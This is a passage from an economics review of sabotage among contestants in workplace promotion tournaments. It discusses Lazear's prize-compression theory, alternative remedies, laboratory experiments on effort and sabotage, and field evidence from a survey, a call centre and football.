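Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, proved versions of both results for three contestants, under conditions on luck that the normal distribution meets. They argue that several prizes can help a firm identify its best people because they redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that able people become willing to enter such contests. They also note that in a contest with several rounds, everybody has a reason to work hard early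 to avoid falling behind and becoming the target.

However, Ana is unlikely to finish last, so switching from one winner to one loser cuts her reward for an extra unit of output from about £1,480 to £460. Cara's reward rises by the same amount. A single losing prize therefore protects the firm's best worker from sabotage but gives her much less reason to work hard. It also can't help when there is only one position to fill.

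### Abolishing the contest or promising equal pay

According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Drago and Turnbull (1991) proposed that where sabotage is a serious threat, there should be no tournament and people should be motivated in some other way. This takes compression to its limit and requires a workable replacement, such as payment for measured output.

The employer must also be able to make and keep a promise that rank will never affect rewards. This is difficult if somebody must eventually be promoted. If workers expect the employer to promote the best performer, they are already in a tournament, whatever their contracts say. Removing rank-based pay may not prevent sabotage either, since people in some laboratory experiments sabotaged each other even when rank had no effect on pay.

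Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008), in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work*, studied an employer who cannot commit to specific payments. In their example, a drug company with a team of two scientists can see whether their project succeeds but can't base pay on each scientist's contribution, so it pays both only if the project succeeds. There seems to be no rivalry in this setting, and if the payments are fixed at the start, each scientist does everything possible to help the other.

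Long projects rarely work like that, because the company learns about its scientists and adjusts their pay along the way. Suppose a success is worth 4 to the company, and each scientist's cost parameter ranges from 8, with the most help from a colleague, to 10, with the most sabotage. If both are at 8, the project has a 79 per cent chance of success and each scientist nets 0.347. If Ana raises Ben's to 10, progress becomes cheaper to get from her than from him, so the company raises her payment for success from 0.500 to 0.528 and cuts his to 0.472. Ana then nets 0.351, slightly more than before.

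Ben has the same incentive, so both end up with costs of 10. The chance of success falls to 74 per cent and each scientist nets only 0.322. A promise to pay both the same amount, whatever it turns out to be, prevents this. Harming Ben can no longer improve Ana's share but would still make the project less likely to succeed, so she helps him. The company's expected profit rises by almost 8 per cent, from 2.210 to 2.381. Bose and colleagues calculate a gain of about 26 per cent if sabotage can double the scientists' costs.

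The two scientists receive equal payments of 0.500 with or without the promise. Without it, each sabotages the other to gain an advantage, but neither gets one. Payroll records would show no prize spread in either case, even though the possibility of unequal pay caused all the damage. The incentive to sabotage therefore depends on how far pay could diverge, which current pay doesn't show.

An employer can keep a promise of equal pay more easily than a promise of fixed payments, because it remains free to raise or lower everyone's pay. Bose and colleagues note that law and social norms in many countries already help to enforce equal pay. An employer who could fix each person's payment in advance would do even better, because the scientists would help each other and the abler one could also earn more.

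The case for equal pay is weaker than the 8 per cent gain suggests, because the model assumes that sabotage takes no effort and carries no penalty. Starting from full cooperation, Ana gains only about 1 per cent by sabotaging Ben, so even a small penalty or slight guilt would stop her. Equal pay can also hurt the abler scientist. In an example where Ana finds the work much easier than Ben does, promising equal pay raises the company's profit by less than 1 per cent and reduces Ana's net gain from 0.348 to 0.334. Equal pay is unnecessary where the scientists' work is strongly complementary, because each then needs the other to do well.

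Bose and colleagues leave open whether the employer should instead limit the difference in pay. They suggest that allowing a small gap may be best when sabotage is hard to carry out. This would be closer to Lazear's compression and would leave some reward for the more able worker.

### What other remedies cost in effort

In Lazear's simplified model, opening the competition to an outside candidate or doubling the cost of sabotage reduces the damage as much as halving the prize spread, without changing effort. The table again starts from a contest in which Ana and Ben each destroy a quarter of the other's work.

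| Per insider | Original contest | Spread halved | One outside candidate | Cost of sabotage doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Output destroyed | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Output left | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Surplus | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.344 | 0.313 |

Chen (2005), in *External recruitment as an incentive device*, argued for considering outside candidates. Ana can sabotage Ben but not an applicant at another company, so sabotage improves her chances only against Ben, while working harder improves them against both. If the outsider is about as strong as the insiders and luck is symmetric, adding the outsider halves the value of sabotage to Ana but doesn't change the value of an extra unit of effort.

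But the outsider wins a third of the time, so the insiders receive less on average and may need higher basic pay to stay. A much weaker outsider would barely affect the contest, and a much stronger one might persuade Ana and Ben to stop trying. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a version in which the firm turns to outsiders only if its own candidates perform poorly, so insiders can protect their chances by working hard. A company can get some of the same benefit from its own distant candidates. Before its break-up, the American telephone company AT&T usually chose its president from its subsidiaries. According to Amegashie, Lazear's explanation was that candidates at head office seemed to sabotage each other more.

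Adding more contestants weakens sabotage for a related reason, which Kai Konrad identified in 2000. If Ana ruins Ben's work, everybody else in the contest benefits, but she alone bears the cost. Konrad called this the "dispersion effect", according to Amegashie. In the simplified model, if each contestant's cost depends on their total sabotage, the share of work destroyed falls from 25 per cent with two equal contestants to 12.5 per cent with three and less than 3 per cent with ten. But with normally distributed luck, the same prize spread produces only about 55 per cent as much effort with ten contestants as with two, so the employer needs a larger spread to maintain effort. The argument fails if one act of sabotage harms every rival at once.

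Heavier penalties discourage sabotage without reducing the reward for work. The table leaves out the resources needed to catch saboteurs, and sabotage may have been a problem because detection was poor. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that in many contests the harshest available punishment is to take away the prize. Drawing on work by Curry and Mongrain about cheating, they suggest giving it to another contestant. Ana then has another reason not to sabotage, because she might receive the prize if Ben is disqualified, but only if she has not been caught herself.

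Taking away the prize works poorly in combination with compression. Suppose Ana risks nothing but the difference between winning and losing, and let $d(s)$ be her chance of being caught. Her expected gain is

$$p(e,s)\,[1-d(s)]\,W.$$

The spread $W$ multiplies both what she could gain from sabotage and what she could lose if detected. If she has no other cost of sabotage, the amount that maximises this expression is the same for any positive spread. Compression then reduces effort and leaves sabotage unchanged, as in Chen's case but for a different reason. If the punishment is instead a fixed fine or dismissal, compression does reduce sabotage, because the punishment doesn't shrink with the spread.

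In a contest with several rounds, the employer can also hide the interim rankings. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider limits on information perhaps the most important remedy, because much of the harm comes from contestants knowing whom to target. If the rankings are public, contestants may hold back in the early rounds to avoid taking the lead and being attacked for it.

In the example with one winner, Ben gains £1,170 by taking a unit from Ana and £145 by taking one from Cara. If he knows that one of them is ahead of him and the other behind, but not which, a unit of sabotage is worth £660 to him on average, while his reward for an extra unit of work is still £1,320. The employer would have to cut the prize spread by 44 per cent to reduce the value of sabotaging Ana by the same amount, and that would lower Ben's reward for work to about £740.

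Hiding the rankings doesn't help against sabotage when there are only two contestants, since each already knows who the rival is. Rankings are also hard to hide among close colleagues, who can often tell which of them are doing well, and impossible to hide where the winners of earlier rounds are public. Bringing in new contestants of unknown ability can restore some of the uncertainty.

### When contestants help each other

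In Matthias Kräkel's 2005 model, which Chowdhury and Gürtler summarise, contestants have a selfish reason to help each other. Each first decides whether to help or sabotage the other, then sees what the other has done and chooses how hard to work. Both work hard when the contest is close, so Ana may help Ben get ahead to spare them both some of that effort.

Suppose the prize spread is £60,000. If the two are level, each has an even chance of winning and effort costs of £20,000, so Ana expects to gain £10,000 on top of the loser's prize. If she helps Ben into a clear lead, her chance of winning falls to one third but her costs fall to £4,000, so she expects to gain £16,000. The employer then faces less sabotage but also gets much less effort.

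Kräkel's mechanism requires effort to drop sharply once one contestant is ahead. With normally distributed luck and steadily rising costs of effort, a lead that reduced Ana's chance of winning to one third would reduce effort by only about 9 per cent, so helping Ben would not be worthwhile. The mechanism is therefore more plausible in contests where a modest lead is nearly decisive or where people give up easily.

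Where it does apply, compression can discourage cooperation. Suppose halving the spread to £30,000 also halves effort in both situations, which cuts the cost of effort to a quarter of what it was. Ana now expects to gain £10,000 if the two are level and £9,000 if she helps Ben, so she no longer helps him. The smaller spread reduces how much she loses by coming second, but it also reduces how much effort she saves by helping Ben, and saving effort was her only reason to cooperate in this example.

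## Laboratory experiments on prize spreads and sabotage

People who sabotage their colleagues try to hide it. Chowdhury and Gürtler noted in 2015 that hardly anyone records sabotage, so field studies outside sport barely existed. A researcher who caught a few saboteurs in a company still wouldn't know how many others had gone undetected, or what each stood to win. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prize spread and the cost of every action, and records what each person does.

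### How effort and sabotage respond to the spread

Harbring and Irlenbusch's 2011 experiment tests Lazear's prediction most directly. Their theoretical model, discussed earlier, favours the widest possible spread. They recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt and put them in groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. One member of each group was the organiser and the other three competed. In each round the organiser offered total pay of either 300 or 600 Talers (200 Talers were worth one euro) and one of five prize spreads, from 0 to 192 Talers. The organiser could also offer no contract, in which case nobody earned anything that round.

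Each contestant then chose a level of effort from 0 to 100 and a level of sabotage from 0 to 50. Every unit of sabotage took one unit of output from each of the two rivals, and luck moved each score by up to 60 units in either direction. In the main version, the instructions avoided loaded words, so contestants picked a "number A" and a "number B".

The model predicts that each extra Taler of spread adds 0.292 units of effort and 0.083 units of sabotage per contestant. The actual increases were 0.110 and 0.041. Both are clearly above zero, so Lazear was right about the direction, but effort rose at only 38 per cent of the predicted rate and sabotage at about half. When the spread widened by 100 Talers, each contestant did 11 more units of work and rivals destroyed about 8 of them, or about three quarters, compared with the 57 per cent that the model predicts.

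The increase was also uneven. The next table shows how much effort and sabotage rose compared with flat pay, using all three main versions of the experiment.

| Prize spread (Talers) | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 |

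The narrowest prize spread, 48 Talers, produced only a third of the extra effort that the widest, 192 Talers, did, but more than half of the extra sabotage. Output under the narrowest spread was no higher than under flat pay. An organiser who narrowed the spread to 48 Talers would therefore still face most of the extra sabotage, and removing those last 48 Talers would mean abolishing the contest.

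I would not rely too heavily on the exact steps, because the organisers chose the spreads themselves. An organiser who found her group hostile might have switched to flat pay in response, in which case the comparison partly reflects which groups got which contract.

### Higher pay, plain words and conversation

Raising total pay from 300 to 600 Talers gave each contestant 100 more, whatever their rank. Effort rose by about 9 units and sabotage stayed the same, although the model predicts no effect because the spread was unchanged. Harbring and Irlenbusch explain the difference by how each response affects a contestant's chance of winning. Working harder reciprocates the organiser's generosity and improves that chance, while stopping sabotage reciprocates it but reduces the chance. Effort was higher with the larger total pay in the last round too, when contestants could no longer earn future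 pay by pleasing the organiser.

However, generosity cost the organiser more than it earned her. She received 3 Talers for every unit of output and bore 30 per cent of the wage bill. The extra output was worth about 72 Talers to her, and the extra pay cost her 90.

Low pay might still provoke sabotage. In a 2005 experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch found that contestants sabotaged more often when the organiser had chosen low prizes than when the prizes were set from outside. That looks like resentment of an organiser who could have chosen higher prizes. The later experiment included a similar comparison, with 12 groups in which total pay was fixed at 300 Talers and the organiser chose only the spread. Effort and sabotage in those groups did not differ significantly from the levels seen when an organiser had chosen 300 over 600. With so few groups, a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

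Two other versions kept the same prizes but changed the setting. In one, the instructions described an employer and three employees and called the two activities "work" and "sabotage". In the other, all four members, including the organiser, could send text messages to the whole group.

| Average per contestant | Neutral wording | Employment wording | Group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, flat pay | 24.9 | 22.2 | 35.5 |
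| Sabotage, flat pay | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Output left, flat pay | 13.6 | 17.6 | 32.6 |
| Effort, contest | 37.9 | 39.4 | 46.8 |
| Sabotage, contest | 11.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Output left, contest | 16.0 | 19.6 | 30.4 |

The employment wording cut average sabotage from 9.5 units to 7.1. Most of the change came under flat pay. In contests, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could easily be chance. Calling the act sabotage seems to shame people mainly when they have nothing to gain from it. However, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "sabotage", because the same instructions also described the numbers game as a workplace.

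Conversation had a much larger effect. Groups that could talk tended to agree on high flat pay in return for hard work. Organisers who could chat chose flat pay in 60 per cent of rounds, compared with 29 per cent in the neutral version, and average output per contestant more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7 units. Organisers and contestants both earned more. These groups compressed prizes by agreement, which they could enforce only by ending the deal. The improvement in effort and sabotage therefore disappeared in the final round, when defectors could no longer be punished later. When groups that could chat still held contests, those contests were nearly as destructive as the ones in other groups.

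### What organisers choose

Harbring and Irlenbusch ran 24 further groups in which contestants could work but not sabotage each other. Organisers in these groups chose contests about 85 per cent of the time, and most often chose the contract that was optimal under the model, the widest prize spread with low pay. When sabotage was possible, organisers chose contests only 59 per cent of the time and no longer chose that contract most often, although it was still optimal under the model.

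In a 2008 study by Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and David Huffman, two contestants competed, and each could sabotage the other only by destroying everything the other had produced. As Harbring and Irlenbusch describe the results, contestants sabotaged less often when the prize spread was small, and organisers were again cautious, setting smaller spreads when sabotage was possible than when it was not.

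These organisers behaved as Lazear expected firms to, and those in the larger experiment lost little by not following the model. The model predicted that going from flat pay to the widest spread would earn an organiser 216 extra Talers per round, but given how contestants actually behaved, it earned only about 42. The organisers presumably avoided wide spreads because they could see how little output was left.

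In other experiments, published in 2005 and 2008, Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the number of contestants and the number of winning prizes. The number of contestants had almost no effect, while a balanced mix of winning and losing prizes seemed to encourage effort. The first result is little evidence against Konrad's argument that sabotage fades in larger contests, because his argument doesn't apply when one act harms every rival, as it does in most laboratory contests.

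### Misreporting a rival's work

That kind of sabotage is rather crude. In an office, Ana rarely needs to destroy Ben's work, because she can get ahead by persuading their manager that it isn't very good. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm studied this in an experiment, reported in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (a 2007 working paper, published in a journal in 2010). They had 160 students, in sessions of eight, spend half an hour preparing real letters for their economics department. The students filled in names, printed the letters and addressed the envelopes by hand.

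Afterwards each student counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. The experimenters also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the outcome, to count all the envelopes and judge whether they could be delivered.

Under the piece rate, students earned $1 for each envelope, adjusted for quality. In the contests, the best producer in the room also received an extra $25. In one kind of contest, only the supervisor's assessment counted towards pay and rank. In the other, pay and rank depended on the average of all eight assessments, so students could hurt one another by giving low marks.

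| Average per student | Piece rate | Contest, only supervisor's marks count | Contest, peers' marks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes completed | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Quality-adjusted output, letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Quality-adjusted output, peers | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The $25 prize raised output by about one envelope when rivals couldn't affect the result. When they could, the same prize left output below the piece-rate level. The letter carrier's assessments showed that students produced, on average, 2.7 fewer good envelopes each than when rivals couldn't affect the result. Peers then undercounted each student's output by another 2.0. The threat of unfair marking therefore reduced real output by more than the marking itself reduced recorded output.

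Carpenter and colleagues attribute the lost effort to students' expectations about how others would report their output. Only 60 per cent of those in the contest with peer marking expected others to report it correctly, compared with 88 per cent across the whole experiment. Once the analysis controls for this expectation, the contest with peer marking no longer shows a drop in output. This explanation is plausible, but the students answered the question at the end of the session, after they had worked and marked each other. Someone who had just undercounted a rival's envelopes might well suspect others of having done the same.

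Only nine of roughly 280 peer counts in the contest where marks mattered were zero, even though students could have maximised their chances by reporting zero for everybody. Students systematically undercounted only rivals who had produced more than they had, and tended to report a lead of four envelopes as three. They marked down quality more freely, where a harsh judgement is easier to defend, even for rivals who had produced the same amount. This fits the theoretical prediction that sabotage falls mainly on the strongest contestants.

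The middle column is harder to explain by strategy alone. Peers' marks had no effect on anyone's pay in that contest, yet students still credited each other with about one envelope too few. The gap is only marginally significant, but under the piece rate students had, if anything, been slightly generous. Carpenter and colleagues attribute nearly half of the underreporting in the other contest to this emotional response. Lazear's mechanism doesn't explain such hostility, but the hostility disappeared when there was no prize, so removing the contest can still prevent it.

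The contest wasn't obviously worth holding, even with honest marking. A room of eight produced about 9.4 more good envelopes for about $34.40 more in pay, so a firm would have needed to value each extra envelope at about $3.67 to break even.

### Facing the same rival again

Whether contestants will meet again also affects how they use sabotage. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010), in *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, varied the prizes in a series of real-effort contests and compared pairs that stayed together with contestants who met a new rival each time. People in the fixed pairs chose sabotage less often but did more damage when they used it. They also used it far less effectively.

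Fear of retaliation would explain the first of these findings, and retaliation itself would explain the second. A victim who wants revenge may sabotage heavily without caring much whether it helps him win. Fixed pairs also performed worse, because the less able participants worked less. Someone who keeps meeting a stronger rival has good reason to give up, whereas a new opponent offers some hope of winning. Keeping rivals together therefore reduces effort, even if it makes sabotage less frequent.

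Harbring, Irlenbusch, Kräkel and Selten (2007) studied contests in which stronger and weaker players could choose whom to sabotage. The amount of sabotage depended on the mix of stronger and weaker players. Revealing the saboteur's identity reduced sabotage overall, though people who learned who had harmed them still retaliated.

### Sabotage without a prize

The main counter-evidence to Lazear's account comes from an experiment in which nobody could earn anything by ranking higher. For *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (2013; journal version 2014), Charness, Masclet and Villeval ran 44 sessions with 585 students in Rennes and Lyon. In each of ten periods, the students were put in new groups of three and spent two minutes turning numbers into letters. The work was dull, and each cubicle had two magazines for anyone who preferred to read. Everyone received the equivalent of one euro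 per period regardless of output, so a person interested only in money would do no work and certainly wouldn't pay to harm others.

In the simplest version the students learned only their own scores and averaged 23.2 correct answers per period. In a second version they also saw how they ranked in their group, and their new partners could see how often they had come first or last. This raised the average to 28.8 and cut the share of students doing no work from 7.8 to 0.6 per cent, so rank alone motivated them considerably.

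A third version let students pay to reduce the others' scores after each period, by up to 20 units per person, at about five cents a unit. In a typical period 6.9 per cent of students sabotaged someone, and 34.7 per cent did so at least once over the ten periods. Those who sabotaged spent about a fifth of that period's wage. They aimed mainly at the person ranked just above them or at someone with the same score, so boredom or random clicking is an unlikely explanation. Students who had just lost points to sabotage also sabotaged more, even though they were now in a new group and couldn't know who had harmed them.

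Students destroyed an average of only about 0.4 units per person per period, but they also produced about 3.3 fewer units when sabotage was possible than when they only saw their rank. That loss was about eight times as large as the direct damage. Even people who neither sabotaged anyone nor were sabotaged in that period worked less. As with the envelopes, people held back because of what others might do.

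In a fourth version, students could instead buy extra units for their own score, which is cheating without sabotage. In a typical period, 15.3 per cent did so. It barely affected how hard people worked. Students grouped with others from their own school bought more units for themselves in this version, but sabotaged each other less in the version that allowed sabotage.

Charness and colleagues also tested the effect of making rank more conspicuous. They showed the top performer a gold medal and the bottom performer a donkey hat, and displayed each person's collection to later partners. The share of students who sabotaged in a typical period doubled to 13.8 per cent, although pay had not changed, and just over half did so at some point. The symbols had widened the gap between first and last place in status, the only thing at stake in this contest.

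One remedy that theory recommends is hiding the rankings, which the same experiment tested in a partial form. When students saw the others' scores only to within two units, they sabotaged about as much as before. But they averaged well over 20 answers, so they would often still have known who was ahead, and the result is weak evidence about what they would do if they had no idea.

These results contradict the assumption that sabotage disappears when the prize spread is zero, but not the prediction that a smaller spread reduces sabotage, since the spread was zero throughout. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's neutral version, contestants under flat pay still chose 5.7 units of sabotage, about half as much as in contests. The fraction was less than a quarter under the employment wording and about a sixth with group chat.

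I would read these figures as upper limits on how much status contributed to sabotage. Contestants can choose too much sabotage by mistake but cannot choose less than zero, so errors raise the average. Sabotage in that experiment also reduced the organiser's income, so some of it may have been revenge for poor pay. The French experiment had no organiser to punish, so it is better evidence that status motivates sabotage.

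Compressing money prizes removes the sabotage that people commit for money, but not the sabotage they commit for status. An employer who equalises pay but publishes a league table leaves the status motive in place and, if the medals are a guide, may strengthen it. To counter that motive, the employer can make rank less visible or give people a reason to see each other as members of one group.

### Sabotage without even a ranking

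Engel and Simon (2025), in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*, removed the ranking as well. In the summer of 2022, 560 people, mostly students from the University of Bonn's participant pool, counted ones and zeros in tables online for about five euros. Some worked alone, and the rest had an anonymous counterpart. In the most competitive conditions, the faster of the two won a bonus. A milder condition had no bonus, but each person would learn the other's time. In the mildest, neither would learn how they compared. Half the pairs could also pay to lengthen the counterpart's recorded time.

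Effort and sabotage both rose as the competition became more intense, as Lazear's model predicts. But in the mildest condition, where sabotage could bring neither money nor status, almost a quarter of participants still paid to sabotage their counterpart. Merely having a counterpart did not make participants work faster. They weren't sabotaging in self-defense, because only one decision in each pair took effect, so nobody whose sabotage succeeded could be sabotaged in return. A second study that checked whether participants had understood the instructions produced the same result.

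With about 60 people in each condition, a quarter is only about 15 people, but the replication makes chance an unlikely explanation. They may have treated any counterpart as an opponent out of habit, or felt that an option in the instructions was there to be used. If the second reason matters much, it also inflates the sabotage in other experiments, including the French one. A difference between two treatments is safer evidence than the level in either one, because the urge to use an available option should be present in both.

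Unequal rewards can also damage relations without any competition. Dutcher and colleagues describe an experiment by Buser and Dreber in which people cooperated less after competing with each other for a prize. They cooperated similarly little when the prize was awarded at random. The unequal outcome may have reduced cooperation, and prize compression would address that even though the participants had nothing left to win.

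### Prizes that grow with everyone's output

In all the contests described so far, the winner's prize was the same no matter how much damage the rivals had done. *Do Output-Dependent Prizes Alleviate the Sabotage Problem in Tournaments?* (2022) reports a classroom experiment with 123 participants in Lörrach, Germany, that changed this. Each member of a group of three chose an effort level from 0 to 40, then decided whether to leave the other two alone or to help or sabotage them by up to 40 units. Help, sabotage and effort all cost the same.

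For 57 participants, the prizes were fixed at 54 points for first place, 10.8 for second and nothing for third. For the other 66, the prizes varied with the group's total output, with half going to the winner and a tenth to the runner-up. In these groups, sabotaging others improved a player's chance of winning but shrank the prize. The experimenters chose the numbers so that these two effects would exactly cancel out for selfish players. The model predicted 24 units of effort in both cases, 24 units of sabotage with fixed prizes, and neither help nor sabotage with variable ones.

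Participants with fixed prizes chose an average of 29.3 units of effort and 4.5 units of sabotage, which was far less sabotage than predicted. Those with variable prizes chose an average of 30.3 units of effort and 6.1 units of help. Because each person's help or sabotage affected both rivals, average output per person before luck was about 42 units under variable prizes and about 20 under fixed ones.

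People stopped sabotaging and kept working just as hard because the prize now depended on what everybody produced. The prize spread did not have to shrink. At those averages, the winner in a variable-prize group would have received about 64 points and the last-placed contestant nothing, a wider gap than the 54 points in the other groups. In the simple version of Lazear's model, no amount of compression can stop sabotage without also reducing effort.

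Self-interest explains only part of the participants' behavior. With a winner's prize of 64, the first unit of sabotage would have raised a participant's expected winnings by about 0.7 points through a better chance of coming first and lowered them by 0.4 points through smaller prizes. A selfish player would therefore have sabotaged, but the participants helped. Perhaps the joint prize made the group feel like a team, or perhaps the words "help" and "sabotage" in the instructions influenced them. Both groups read the same wording, so it can't explain the difference between them. The participants also played only once, so nobody had yet lost to a person they had helped, and they might not have kept helping over thirty rounds.

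### Small stakes and permitted sabotage

The prizes in most of these experiments were small. The widest spread in Harbring and Irlenbusch's contests was worth 96 cents a round, though the envelope contest offered $25, about twice what students earned from their output. Charness and colleagues argue that people who sabotage for trifling sums would do so more readily for large ones. That seems right when the motive is money, provided the risks don't grow as fast as the rewards, but it is less clear when the motive is status. A student who will pay 20 cents to avoid finishing last in an experiment may not pay a fifth of a month's salary to avoid it at work, though finishing last in a career also hurts more. The balance between the two motives could therefore be quite different in a firm than in the laboratory.

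Nearly all the participants were students in Germany, France or the United States, and Charness and colleagues accept that their findings probably apply only to highly educated people. A more specific weakness is that most participants, unlike coworkers, had no shared history and did not expect to work together afterwards. Judging by the effects of conversation and of belonging to the same school, these ties should make coworkers gentler with each other, but coworkers have also had more time to develop grudges.

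The largest difference from ordinary life is that the experimenters offered sabotage as an option, protected anyone who chose it from punishment and usually kept their identity secret. These conditions encourage sabotage, but participants may also have behaved better than usual because researchers were watching. The share of students who sabotaged is therefore a poor guide to how many employees would.

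Compression works best when people won't sabotage anyone until the prize spread passes some threshold, and the risk of dismissal could create such a threshold. Laboratory contests remove that risk by permitting sabotage, and sabotage in them rises with the spread from the smallest prize onwards. They give good evidence that money makes willing saboteurs do more damage, but they don't show how large a prize it takes to make someone start when they would lose their job if caught.

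## Evidence from workplaces and sport

In the simplified version of Lazear's model, contestants sabotage each other more when the prize spread is wide, when sabotage is easy and when a near-tie is likely. Researchers have found workplaces and sports in which one of these conditions changed. Only a change in the prize spread tests compression directly. Researchers can use the other changes to test whether contestants respond to incentives at all, but not to predict the effect of narrower pay gaps.

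### Promotion and helping in Australian workplaces

Chowdhury and Gürtler name one early exception to the lack of field studies outside sport, Drago and Garvey's *Incentives for Helping on the Job* (1998). It found that Australian employees helped each other less, and put more effort into their own work, where promotion incentives were strong.

Drago and Garvey's data came from a 1988 survey of non-supervisory staff at 23 workplaces, mostly in manufacturing. They reported in their 1993 working paper that 839 of 2,066 employees returned usable answers. Researchers visited each workplace and grouped employees who did similar jobs near each other, which gave a main sample of 723 people in 82 groups.

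Few people will admit to being unhelpful, so the questionnaire asked respondents how often fellow employees refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery. About 56 per cent answered "never", and 9 per cent answered "frequently" or "very frequently".

Firms don't publish their promotion prizes, so Drago and Garvey estimated them from pay. They predicted each person's weekly earnings from schooling, job tenure, hours, occupation and similar facts, and treated anything above the prediction as winnings from past contests. They calculated a group's expected prize by multiplying the average winnings of those who had any by the share of the group with winnings.

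Workers shared their tools less in groups with larger expected prizes. In groups of longer-serving workers, raising the expected prize from about $30 to $63 a week cut the estimated chance that a colleague never refused to share tools from 51.5 to 47.3 per cent. The prize alone would have cut it to 41.6 per cent, but it reduced sharing less in groups that often met their supervisor to discuss work. Drago and Garvey's explanation is that supervisors who see more of the work can give credit for helping.

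Workers in groups with larger prizes were also absent less often, which suggests they were trying harder. Both results fit Lazear's model. There was less support for Levine's theory that unequal pay itself weakens cooperation, because ordinary measures of pay inequality within a group did not predict how often people refused to share.

However, the estimated prize is a doubtful measure, because someone may earn more than predicted for a skill the survey missed. A machinist who runs an expensive lathe might be well paid and also reluctant to let anyone else touch it, even if nobody in the group is competing for promotion.

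Drago and Garvey also acknowledge that firms choose their own pay structures. A firm whose work depends on mutual help has good reason to keep promotion prizes small, so small prizes would go with a lot of helping even if prizes had no effect on how employees behave. Comparing groups within the same workplace removes differences between firms, and in the full sample larger prizes still went with less sharing. But among the longer-serving groups, which produced the figures above, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

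The Japanese survey by Tachibanaki and Takeuchi is further from a test of the theory, because it measured attitudes and pay but neither helping nor sabotage. Men, younger employees and better-paid employees scored as more hawkish. The link with pay could mean that hawks win promotions, or that people whose careers are going well give more ambitious answers. Among all employees aged 30 to 49, industries with more hawks had slightly less equal pay (a correlation of +0.29), whereas one would expect more equal pay if firms compressed it to restrain hawks.

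### A call centre with and without a prize

Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, assigned pay at random, which avoided the problem of firms choosing how they pay workers. They hired 81 people through a Chicago job board to work one two-and-a-half-hour shift phoning for donations to a charity.

Each caller worked through a list that mixed "warm" contacts, who had given in the past three years, with "cold" ones from telephone directories. Warm contacts pledged money in 7.1 per cent of calls and cold contacts in 0.6 per cent. Callers had instructions to take the numbers in order, but they could skip a cold number and pretend to have tried it.

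If a caller falsely marked a number as unanswered, it stayed on the list for the next caller, who was also her rival in the contests. If she falsely marked it as a wrong number or a refusal, it came off the list, which saved her time without burdening anyone else. Flory and colleagues classed the first as sabotage and the second as cheating without sabotage. They used the phone records to check which numbers each caller had dialled.

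| | Flat pay | Contest | Contest with higher base pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the shift | $30 | $20 or $40 | $40 or $60 |
| Prize spread | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Number of workers | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Skipped a cold number and lied about it | 50% | 94% | 69% |
| Left a skipped number for the next caller | 31% | 63% | 47% |
| Removed a skipped number from the list | 31% | 69% | 50% |

The contest clearly led more people to break the rules, but the evidence that it led more people to sabotage is weaker. The increase from 31 to 63 per cent is a difference of five people, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

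It is also unclear how many of these callers meant to harm anyone. A caller who wanted to hurt her rival would have marked every skipped number as unanswered, which was just as easy as removing it, yet removals rose slightly more than false marks did. She could also have crossed off warm contacts she had not reached, depriving her rival of likely donors. Callers did this four times in the contest and three times under flat pay. Most of them seem to have been saving time on unpromising calls, and any burden on the rival was a side effect. Much of this was not sabotage under the definition that requires a motive.

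In the third pay scheme, the winner and the loser each received $20 more, and callers were told that this was more than the advertisement had promised. Lazear's model predicts no change in sabotage, because the prize spread stayed the same. The share of callers who sabotaged fell from 63 to 47 per cent, but this drop could easily be due to chance. The fall in lying of any kind, from 94 to 69 per cent, is somewhat less likely to be.

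Flory and colleagues attribute the improvement to gratitude towards the employer that spread to coworkers. Alternatively, people may judge a prize relative to their pay. The winner earned twice as much as the loser in the ordinary contest but only one and a half times as much in the better-paid one, so the gap may have felt smaller. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's laboratory contests, higher total pay raised effort and left sabotage unchanged, and the call-centre sample is too small to overturn that result.

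The contest alone did little for fundraising. Callers reported somewhat more pledges than under flat pay, but no other performance measure showed a statistically significant improvement. In the contest with higher base pay, 53 per cent of callers brought in at least one actual donation, compared with 12.5 per cent under flat pay. Abolishing the ordinary contest would probably have reduced misbehaviour at this employer with little loss of donations, but keeping the prize and raising everyone's pay might have worked even better.

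When Flory and colleagues let 17 other callers choose between flat pay and the ordinary contest, only one chose to compete. Some may have chosen flat pay because they disliked waiting a few days for the bonus. But if workers generally dislike contests, an employer would have to pay more to fill jobs that involve one, and that cost gives the firm in Lazear's model a reason to compress pay.

### Three points for a win

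In the 1995/96 season, Spain's top football division began awarding three points for a win instead of two. A draw still earned one point and a defeat none. The league wanted more attacking play, but the change also widened the gap between winning and losing.

Under the new rule, a leading team that let in an equaliser lost two points instead of one. An equaliser still earned a trailing team one point, although going on to win had become more valuable. If teams responded to these incentives, the extra sabotage should have come mainly from teams trying to protect a lead.

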